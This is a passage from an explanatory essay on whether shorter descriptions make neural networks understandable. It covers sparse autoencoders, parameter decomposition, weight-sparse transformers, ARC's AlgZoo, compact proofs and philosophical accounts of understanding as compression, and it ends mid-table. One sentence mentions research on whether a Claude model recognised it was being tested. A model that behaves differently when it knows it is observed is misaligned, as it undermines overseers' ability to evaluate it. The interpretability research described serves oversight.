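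Minimising L₀ alone gives absurd results. The sparsest autoencoder has a separate dictionary entry for every pattern of activity, so L₀ is always 1, and each "feature" is just the number of an example. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, therefore proposed minimising the total description length instead. To send the activity for one token to a friend, the sender has to state which of the D dictionary entries are active and how strongly. If each strength takes B bits, the message needs at most about

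L₀ · (B + log₂ D)

bits. A longer dictionary can reduce L₀, but it takes more bits to say which entry is meant. The paper applies the formula to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with strengths of 7 bits.

| What the sender transmits | Active entries | Dictionary entries | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity itself | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| The code of a typical sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
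| The number of the matching example | 1 | about 10⁶⁰² | about 2,006 |

The last dictionary has an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Its code is the sparsest but not the shortest. The gap is much smaller than the paper's figure of 13,993 bits implies, because the paper multiplies by B where its own formula adds B.

The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, because its reconstruction misses about 7 percent of the variation in the activity, while the other two methods miss nothing. The figures also leave out the dictionary, which the sender has to transmit only once. The autoencoder's dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers. At 8 bits per number, the autoencoder's shorter descriptions would save enough bits to offset the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens. No amount of data could offset a dictionary with 10⁶⁰² entries.

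Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared versions that reproduced the images equally well. Those with small dictionaries and many active entries learned dots and small fragments. Those with very large dictionaries and few active entries learned almost complete digits that resembled individual training images. The version with the shortest total code learned pen strokes, which can be combined into many different digits.

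Description length can also help to decide when to give a combination of features its own entry. Suppose features A and B each occur in 10 percent of cases. An autoencoder could store two entries, one for each feature, or three, for "only A", "only B" and "both". Three entries always give the lower L₀, because one active entry replaces two whenever A and B occur together. But if A and B are independent, three entries take 0.954 bits per case, while two take 0.938. If A and B occur together in 8 percent of cases, three entries take only 0.685 bits, so adding the combined entry shortens the description.

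Besides a short code, the paper requires that a reader be able to understand each feature separately and then add up the explanations. Otherwise, the reader might have to study how the features interact, and a dictionary of 25,000 entries has 312 million pairs. This condition excludes codes like the surveyor's compressed archive, which is short but has no parts that mean anything individually.

The authors hope that description length will reduce the need for expensive human ratings. But their evidence that it picks out readable features is their own judgment that pen strokes look more sensible than dots or whole digits, which they did not test on other readers.

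### Taking apart the weights

Sparse autoencoders describe the results of a network's calculations, while parameter decomposition works on the weights that perform them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied parameter decomposition to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table that represents its vocabulary.

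The method writes each of the model's 24 weight matrices as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent detects how strongly the incoming activity points in one direction and writes a proportional amount in another direction. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the subcomponents and these estimates to meet four requirements:

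- The subcomponents add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible are important for any one token.
- The model's output stays nearly the same when the unimportant ones are weakened or removed in any combination.
- Each subcomponent is simple, which the method encourages by penalising those that are important too often.

The third requirement rules out a trivial solution in which each training text gets its own component, which produces the right output for that text and is marked as the only important one. Each output would then have a very short explanation, a single component, but together the components would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. If the components for other texts can also be switched on, they interfere and make the output wrong.

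There are too many combinations to check every one, so the method tries random ones and also searches for those that do the most damage. This search is the main difference from the team's earlier method.

After training, 9,972 subcomponents were in use. On average, 205 of them were important for any one token. These 205 contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1 to 3 percent as many as the original matrices. The full set contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices it replaces. The method therefore greatly shortens the description of each calculation, but may not shorten the description of the whole network.

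The shorter descriptions also lose accuracy. The last column of the table below shows how far into training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the important ones | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 subcomponents therefore explain a model about as good as the original was after 12 percent of its training. The decomposition also fails if the search for damaging combinations is thorough enough. The difference between the model's predictions and the original's, measured so that 0 means identical, rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete robustness necessary, because a thorough search can exploit random interference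 between unused parts, but they think much more robustness is achievable.

One of their case studies shows the conflict between short and faithful explanations. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">". Just 14 subcomponents are enough to produce this prediction if all the others are switched off completely, but this circuit fails if the search can switch some of the others back on. For a similar prediction one step earlier, after "u", the circuit that passed this stricter test had 162 subcomponents.

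The method did avoid needless splitting. When given up to eight times as many subcomponents, it still used only 6,500 to 7,000 of them (by a slightly different count). Transcoders, a related type of dictionary for a network's layers, used nearly all the entries they were given.

To measure readability, the researchers showed a language model several texts where a subcomponent was important and one where it was not, and asked which was the odd one out. Subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder entries, once the researchers ignored cases of very low importance. This tests whether a subcomponent responds to a recognisable kind of text, not whether a person can predict what the network will do.

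Changing the weights by hand is a more practical test. The researchers found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, ":o". This worked, with limited effects on other text. An adapter trained on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects, and the researchers admit that they picked an easy case. But the manual edit required no training and changed only one subcomponent, whose role they understood.

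In their discussion, they concede that their method minimises the description of the weights that take part, although they want a short description of the computation, meaning the steps that turn an input into an output. They call the description of the weights "merely a proxy measure". A few simple subcomponents can still interact in complicated ways when their outputs pass through the network's neurons, just as cellular automata with eight-bit rules can behave in complicated ways.

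The diagrams in the case studies have the same limitation. They show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagrams alone. Bushnaq and colleagues say there is not yet a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

### When a shorter description is also a clearer one

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to state when compression helps a reader. They distinguish what a model computes from how its parts are connected. A refinement changes the parts and connections but leaves the computation at least approximately the same. It is compressive if the new version takes fewer bits to write down, counting both the diagram of connections and the contents of each part.

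Their example is a classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each box or wire in the diagram takes 16.

| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| Separate boxes, but the colour part also reads from the animal part | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
| The same without that connection | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

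The last version is the shortest of the three and also the clearest, because a reader can study animals and colours separately. It could be shorter still. The classifier only multiplies and adds, so the two boxes on the animal side can be merged into one with 64 weights instead of 136, which brings the total to 1,136 bits by the same count. But merging removes whatever the intermediate step represented, and a reader who found that step helpful would prefer the longer version.

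Gauderis and colleagues allow for this by adding a second description length, the number of bits needed to relate the parts to concepts the reader already has. A refinement improves the explanation only if it shortens the first length by at least as many bits as it adds to the second. They can calculate the first length but have no way to measure the second, which depends on the reader.

They prove that compression always helps if the code meets one condition: representations with shorter codes must never be harder to interpret. The proof is correct, but the condition assumes the conclusion. Designing such a code requires knowing which representations people find easier to interpret, and description length was supposed to remove the need to know that.

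To explain why ordinary compression might come close, they rely on a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi called the weak principle of explanatory optimism. It holds roughly that people can understand most of an intelligent system's important behaviour if the explanations the system implicitly uses are not too complex. A model that does a task well has to exploit regularities in the task, and people often have concepts for the same regularities. Compression that keeps only the important behaviour should then leave something people recognise. The pen strokes in the MNIST experiment fit this idea.

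Perfect chess does not fit it, because human players can't use the short program that contains all the regularities of perfect play. The paper notes that standard description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and suggests epiplexity as a possible replacement.

None of the paper's formal results depend on the conjecture. If it is false for some model, the authors expect that a suitable code will reveal this, because no refinement will shorten the description. In practice, researchers can only observe that they haven't found a refinement that shortens it. If one-way functions exist, a much shorter description may exist but take too long to find.

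The paper also cites a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a manageable number of steps, each involving only a few variables, which suggests that the diagrams need not become impossibly large. However, encryption also breaks down into simple steps like these, and the files it produces are unreadable.

### Training a network to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to be easier to read from the start, instead of taking finished ones apart. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

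The networks learned to predict Python code. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tests with two possible answers, such as whether a single or double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each test, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, a typical probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. They measured the size of the remaining network, called a circuit, by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its parts.

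On average, circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's few parts severely damaged the full network's performance on the test, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the place where the text should end. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

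Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. From this description, the researchers predicted that the network would lose track of the nesting in long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The network did make this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability.

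People who had studied the circuit correctly predicted how the whole network would behave on new inputs, which is much stronger evidence of comprehensibility than a low bit count. However, the researchers interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller and easier to read but the predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both the circuits and the predictions. The researchers say that such networks are extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best models. They have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

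The benefit of a larger network is hard to explain if shorter descriptions are always clearer. A description of a sparse network has to include which weights are not zero. Locating 10 million nonzero weights takes about 81 million bits in a network of a billion weights, and about 114 million bits in a network of 10 billion. The larger network therefore has the longer description, although its circuits are smaller. The extra bits make it easier to find what matters, like an index added to a compressed text.

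A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse networks had their own explanation, a far larger share than in ordinary networks. This matters because the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Weights of zero need no explanation, so a large fraction of all weights in a sparse network can be explained individually.

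Gao and colleagues also tried to apply their method to existing networks. They trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with simple translations between the two at every layer, so that researchers could study the sparse network instead. They describe these results as preliminary.

### Complete maps and useful parts

Researchers have become less confident that one method will produce a complete map of a large model. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outsider's guide to the field, describes how early enthusiasm for dictionaries of features had faded by 2024 and 2025. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and a feature that seemed to stand for "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. For practical work such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually did at least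 as well as the maps. Researchers have since turned to many techniques, each useful for only some questions.

Some teams have also changed their goals. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a team that now judges its work by measurable progress on safety problems in current models. The talk's first case study is research at Anthropic on whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested. A partial account can be enough to answer such a question, just as the description of the bracket circuit was enough to predict mistakes in long lists.

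Others have become more hopeful about complete accounts. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons in large language models are readable as they are, and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate that in Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, a neuron's positive or negative activity has one main function in about 90 percent of cases, often with a few related ones. thezvi considers the finding important but warns against comparing it directly with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent, and doubts it means interpretability will soon be solved. Knowing each neuron's main function would make a network much easier to inspect, but researchers would still have to work out how millions of neurons together produce an answer.

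## Attempts to explain very small networks completely

A network can be hard to explain even when its description is short. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that tries to predict the behaviour of AI systems from their weights, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks. They have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. At 32 bits per parameter, the largest takes up about 45,000 bits, a fifth of the information in the record-breaking recitation of π, so a person could in principle memorise it. But the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters and failed to explain it completely.

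### What ARC counts as an explanation

ARC wants an explanation to yield a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights. Someone who tests a network on 1,000 lists and sees 950 right answers knows roughly how accurate it is, but not why. A mechanistic estimate must not rely on the assumption that untested cases resemble tested ones.

ARC's 2026 research overview illustrates this rule with the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen numbers do, the sampling estimate is 60 percent. A mechanistic estimate might start by assuming that half of all numbers do, independently of one another. The sample then adds only ten unexpected cases among a billion, so the estimate stays at almost exactly 50 percent. If the assumption is wrong, ARC expects there to be a reason that someone could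 find and add to the estimate.

ARC judges such estimates in two ways. One compares their error with that of random testing for the same amount of computation. The other is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced in 2024:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once it is given.

Both parts are measured in bits. The 2024 example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. It outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs, although it looks random.

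| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true for three quarters of random inputs | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also, every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

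The last observation implies that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers. One of them must therefore be true, so the final OR is always true.

Minimum description length would replace the whole circuit with the statement "always true". Surprise accounting instead requires an explanation of why this particular circuit behaves that way. The bit counts depend on a convention. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit because AND was the only alternative, and with four possible types of gate it would take two. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of language matters most for small objects.

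ARC calls an understanding full if the total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimisation that went into the network. Roughly speaking, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would perform as well as the trained ones, training supplied 40 bits. By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

### Ten parameters and 40 bits

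The AlgZoo networks for the second-largest number read a list one number at a time and keep a record of it in a few neurons. After each number x, they update the neurons' values h by the rule

h ← ReLU(W·h + v·x),

where W and v contain weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. At the end, the network calculates a score for each position in the list and picks the highest. With d neurons and n numbers, it has d² + d + nd parameters.

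The smallest network ARC describes has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it has 10 parameters. Its task is to identify the second-largest number, which in a list of two is the smaller one, and it gets this wrong about once in 13,000 lists.

ARC also built a perfect version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. After the network reads the numbers a and b, one neuron contains b − a and the other contains a − b, with negative values replaced by 0. The active neuron therefore shows which number is smaller. For the list 3, 5 the neurons contain 2 and 0, and for 5, 3 they contain 0 and 2.

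The trained network does nearly the same. The difference between its two scores is always pa − qb, where p and q are positive and their values depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four of the regions, the answer is right as long as the appropriate coefficient is the larger one. The other two regions contain the line where a equals b, so p and q have to be almost equal there. They agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

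| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of the 4 weights between neurons is larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| The near-equality of the coefficients in two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

Almost no surprise remains after that. The explanation implies one error in 2π × 2,048 lists, or about 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. ARC made this estimate with a few calculations, whereas random testing would have required tens of thousands of lists.

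ARC considers this a full understanding because training probably had to supply about 40 bits too, mostly to make the coefficients nearly equal. The figure for training is a judgement, and the only firm upper limit on it is the size of the weights, which is 320 bits at 32 bits per weight.

### Why checking every case stops working

ARC's explanation of the 10-parameter network goes through the regions one by one. This method fails for networks that take more steps, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a network read ten numbers and each one only tripled the number of regions, there would be 59,049 regions. Even at one bit per region, the explanation would contain more surprise than the 13,824 bits in 432 parameters.

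Training can't have supplied more bits than the weights contain. An explanation longer than the weights must therefore treat many facts that share a cause as separate coincidences. Such an explanation would also take far more work than testing the network.

Symmetry is one way to avoid checking every region. In the hand-built network with two neurons, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the neurons' values and reverses the scores, so checking half of the regions is enough to know what happens in the others.

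ARC used symmetries to explain a network with four neurons and 32 parameters that reads three numbers and is right 98.5 percent of the time. The symmetries are only approximate, so treating them as exact saves work but introduces some error. Notes by ARC's Jacob Hilton give two estimates of the network's accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as random testing. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. The analysis let a collaborator build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

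### The network with 432 parameters

The next network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC could not go through its regions, so its researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable function. After rescaling, they found a few that are nearly independent of the rest. If the weights of these neurons had exactly the round values they approximate, the list 3, 7, 5, 9 would produce the following values:

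| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Neuron 2 contains the largest number before the latest one. Neuron 4 contains the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, and neuron 7 the amount by which it falls short. Neurons 1 and 6 compute the maximum without one particular recent number, and subtract the latest number from it. Such "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because the maximum changes only if the number removed is the largest, in which case it drops to the second-largest.

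ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that calculates all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99 percent of the time. It has 22 neurons, which gives it 726 parameters. This network is larger than the trained one, but it works better and people understand it.

But the hand-built network doesn't explain the trained one. ARC has accounted for five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have many connections to one another, and most have no known counterpart in the hand-built network. The five descriptions are also approximations, and ARC has not worked out how their errors affect the answer. It therefore can't deduce from the weights why the accuracy is 95.3 percent rather than, say, 80.

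Random testing is hard to beat here because it takes so little computation. About 450 random lists estimate the accuracy to within roughly one percentage point. Each list takes 2,880 multiplications, so the whole test takes about 1.3 million, which a laptop can do almost instantly. ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that does as well with the same computation, and says it would consider success a major breakthrough.

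### Attempts by readers, and later work

Two readers posted attempts under ARC's announcement. One found that four neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared (R² = 0.992). This reader called the result far from complete because it left out most neurons and did not explain how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

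The other reader, Martin Keane, found that the network's internal state moves along a spiral as it reads the list. The output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position, and a smaller correction depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. When Keane replaced every number except the two largest with zero, the network made no mistakes, so its errors must come from interference by the other eight numbers.

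ARC replied that Keane seemed to be getting close, and asked for a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights rather than observed. Keane then worked out which neurons are active for each pair of positions of the two largest numbers. Given the active neurons, the network reduces to a different linear calculation for each of the 90 ordered pairs. This explanation comes closer to what ARC asked for, but it still leaves out the other eight numbers and doesn't estimate the accuracy.

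Neither people nor AI seem to have found a solution since then. In June 2026, ARC still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". It announced a contest with at least \$100,000 in prizes for estimating the average output of networks with random weights, and encouraged contestants to use language models. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase, with networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, accepted entries until 17 October 2026.

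Random networks are easier because there is no learned structure to find. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated how the averages of the neurons' values, their correlations and some finer statistics change from one layer to the next. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat random testing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage disappears as networks get deeper.

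The failure to explain the 432-parameter network doesn't prove that a full explanation is impossible, since few people have tried. ARC expects a solution to require a largely automatic method. In principle, weights alone can hide how a program works. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching networks during training. The possibility of scrambling is no reason to think that the AlgZoo networks can't be explained, because nobody scrambled them on purpose.

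ARC's standard is also much stricter than comprehensibility. The sentence "it picks the second-largest number" correctly predicts 95.3 percent of the network's answers. People who know about the leave-one-out maximums can also partly explain why. Similarly, people know Antihydra's rules but not whether it halts.

AlgZoo shows that a short description of a network isn't enough to understand it fully. The network's 432 parameters would fit on a few pages, and a computer can read any of them instantly, yet specialists can't deduce from them how often the network is right.

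### One function, several mechanisms

A network's behaviour can be perfectly clear while its mechanism is not. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. This rule gives all 3,481 correct answers, but the networks computed them in different ways.

Some networks used what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. They placed the numbers around a circle and added the angles, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. This requires multiplication, which the networks performed with attention, the part of a transformer that determines which inputs to combine.

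Other networks used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway along the straight line between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the halfway points for 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all lie on one line through the centre, and all three pairs add up to 1 o'clock. The network only has to determine which line the point is on. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The halfway point is the centre both for 12 and 6 and for 1 and 7, although their sums differ. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One network was right 32.8 percent of the time with one circle, 91.4 percent with three and 100 percent with six.

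The two methods can be told apart by the score that each possible answer c receives for the inputs a and b:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the correct answer, but the Pizza score also depends on the difference between a and b. When Zhong and colleagues gradually weakened the attention, the networks switched from Clock to Pizza fairly abruptly. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 percent among networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks' methods for later study.

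Whether Clock and Pizza count as different also depends on the level of detail. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number below 15. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks narrows the answer down to numbers at roughly regular intervals, and several groups together single out one. This explanation covers both types of network but leaves out the details that distinguish them.

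Networks trained on tasks other than arithmetic also vary in this way. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision tasks and found that networks with equally good results can work very differently inside. A short description of a task therefore does not describe how a given network does it.

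### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried an even stricter standard before AlgZoo, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and used the weights to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. In these networks, attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number, so the largest gets most of the weight and the network copies it to the output.

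They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it, and compared 102 strategies.

| Type of proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16,777,216 inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group and assume the worst about them | about 2 million | 70.2% |
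| The same, without a trick for combining errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the network. The second works because the network's structure guarantees that if the network is right on certain simple lists, it is also right on more varied ones. The shortest proofs use nearly everything that Gross and colleagues know about the mechanism. Proofs of similar length gave better guarantees for networks whose attention more closely matched the simple description, so the method also measures faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade explanations from any source for accuracy and simplicity.

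The guarantees get weaker because a proof must allow for the largest error that anything it leaves unexplained could cause. Each weight matrix differs slightly from its simple description. These differences have little effect in the actual network, but their worst-case effect is orders of magnitude larger. Similar interference between unused parts makes parameter decomposition fail under a thorough search. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up.

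ARC concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks, and prefers to assume that the unexplained parts are unrelated until someone finds a connection. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, applied this approach to one of the same networks, and his estimates were much closer to its true accuracy than the accuracy the proofs had guaranteed. But unlike a proof, such an estimate can be wrong.

Compact proofs may also be too long for a person to follow, since even the shortest in the table take about two million operations. Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights into the network.

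### Small networks that do have short explanations

Researchers have translated some small networks into complete programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates transformers into RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to a transformer's operations. For simple algorithmic tasks, the translation worked for exactly the networks that could also handle inputs longer than those in training. For example, it worked for a network that finds the most frequent symbol, which was still 98.4 percent accurate on inputs two to three times as long. It failed for a network that reverses a sequence, which was perfect on short inputs but always wrong on the longest. Most networks trained on tasks based on formal languages followed the same pattern, with five exceptions.

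This suggests that a network is easier to explain if it has learned a general method rather than a collection of approximations that happen to work on its training data. The 432-parameter network may have learned such approximations, since it always reads exactly ten numbers and still gets nearly 5 percent of the lists wrong.

Networks are also easier to explain when they are designed with the explanation in mind. *Weights to Code* (2026) reports extracting programs of 22 to 34 lines from transformers restricted to discrete operations, for tasks such as adding the last two numbers or simulating a spring. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), AI models wrote the weights of networks for 17 tasks directly instead of training them. A description of at most 200 words was enough to rebuild the best network for each task. On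 the algorithmic tasks, the rebuilt networks made no errors and had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals.

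## Philosophical arguments: whether understanding is compression and whether opacity was unavoidable

If 200 words are enough to rebuild a network, it seems natural to say that anyone who has those words understands it. Gregory Chaitin turned this idea into a general account of understanding, with the slogan "comprehension is compression". In *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005), he treats a scientific theory as a computer program that calculates the facts, and holds that smaller programs are better theories.

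This answered an old problem. In 1686, Leibniz pointed out that some equation passes through any finite set of points, even random ones, although the equation will then be extremely complicated. In 1932, the mathematician Hermann Weyl argued that if laws can be as complicated as we like, the idea of a law becomes empty, because there is always a law. Chaitin solves this by counting bits. A theory succeeds to the extent that it is shorter than the facts. A program that contains the facts and prints them always exists, but it explains nothing because it is as long as the facts.

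Chaitin accepts that people understood things before there were computers, but says they couldn't measure how well. He proposes the degree of compression as the measure. Because this leaves out running time, the short program for perfect chess would count as one of the best theories ever written, even though it takes far too long to run to help anyone choose a move.

### Fewer assumptions, and the reader

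Philosophers of science had a similar idea that didn't involve bits. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent assumptions we have to accept. For example, Newton's laws cover the planets, the tides and falling stones, which previously needed separate laws. Friedman counted only assumptions that people could accept independently of one another, because otherwise anyone could join ten laws with "and" and count the result as one law. Philip Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead, so that a theory unifies a subject if scientists can derive many conclusions by reusing a few patterns.

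The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that a highly unified system can be very hard to use. Logicians usually work with several connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not", but a single one, the Sheffer stroke, can replace them all. It is written A ↑ B and means "not both A and B". In 1917, Jean Nicod derived all of propositional logic from one axiom written with this symbol. But in this notation "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and "A if and only if B" becomes (A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)).

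An explanation's value also depends on who reads it. *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the equations of general relativity, which may show a physicist why the sun bends starlight but mean nothing to someone without the training.

Wilkenfeld's definition of understanding in *Understanding as Compression* (2018) includes the reader. One person understands a subject better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. Usefulness depends on the context. The definition covers the representation and the mental process that unpacks it, and the person must also have some idea of which information is relevant.

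A student who has crammed for a logic exam might be able to recite more facts than the teacher, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps. The teacher hasn't memorised the derivation but can reconstruct it from a few rules. Wilkenfeld also recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised a whole proof about a logic whose only connective was the Sheffer stroke. That student would have been lost after forgetting a single step.

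This definition avoids the problem with perfect chess. Someone who has the program but can't carry it out in their head lacks the necessary mental process. Running it on a computer doesn't help because, according to Wilkenfeld, people who only know which button to press don't understand much. Nicod's axiom isn't a counterexample either, since most people could only memorise proofs in that system, not reconstruct them.

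Wilkenfeld's strongest argument is about the limits of the mind. Someone's understanding can't consist of a representation too complicated for them to hold in mind, so if the subject is vastly complicated, the representation must be simpler than the subject. This is a convincing argument that people have to compress complicated subjects to understand them, but it doesn't show that understanding consists of compression. For that, Wilkenfeld relies mainly on intuitions about examples and says so openly.

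Some examples are awkward for the theory. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands that her father was late because a meeting ran long, although she doesn't seem to have compressed anything. Wilkenfeld replies that the definition only compares people's understanding, and that an adult who has sat through such meetings understands the lateness better. This is true, but it doesn't explain what the child's understanding consists of.

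In another example, 22 measurements lie near a simple curve with three coefficients. Recording them exactly with this curve takes 25 numbers, the three coefficients and 22 corrections. A much more complicated curve with 11 coefficients might fit so closely that it needs no corrections. Wilkenfeld accepts that the complicated curve gives a better understanding of these 22 measurements, and that the simple one is better only for understanding their place in the wider world, because it predicts new measurements more accurately. Prediction therefore explains much of what the theory attributes to compression.

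### Kepler and the stenographer

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) make prediction central to understanding. They compare two ways of compressing the astronomer Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary records. Johannes Kepler reduced them to three laws, while a stenographer could have rewritten them in shorthand. Both methods compress the records, but only Kepler's laws improve anyone's understanding of the planets.

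Some invented figures show how large the difference is. Suppose a catalogue gives 10,000 positions of one planet at fixed times, each as an angle to the nearest sixtieth of a degree, which allows 21,600 possible values. Suppose also that Kepler's laws narrow each position to five equally likely values.

| Version of the catalogue | Bits per position | Total | Possible values for the next position |
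|---|---|---|---|
| Written out in eight characters | 64 | 640,000 bits | 21,600 |
| The best shorthand for angles | 14.4 | 144,000 bits | 21,600 |
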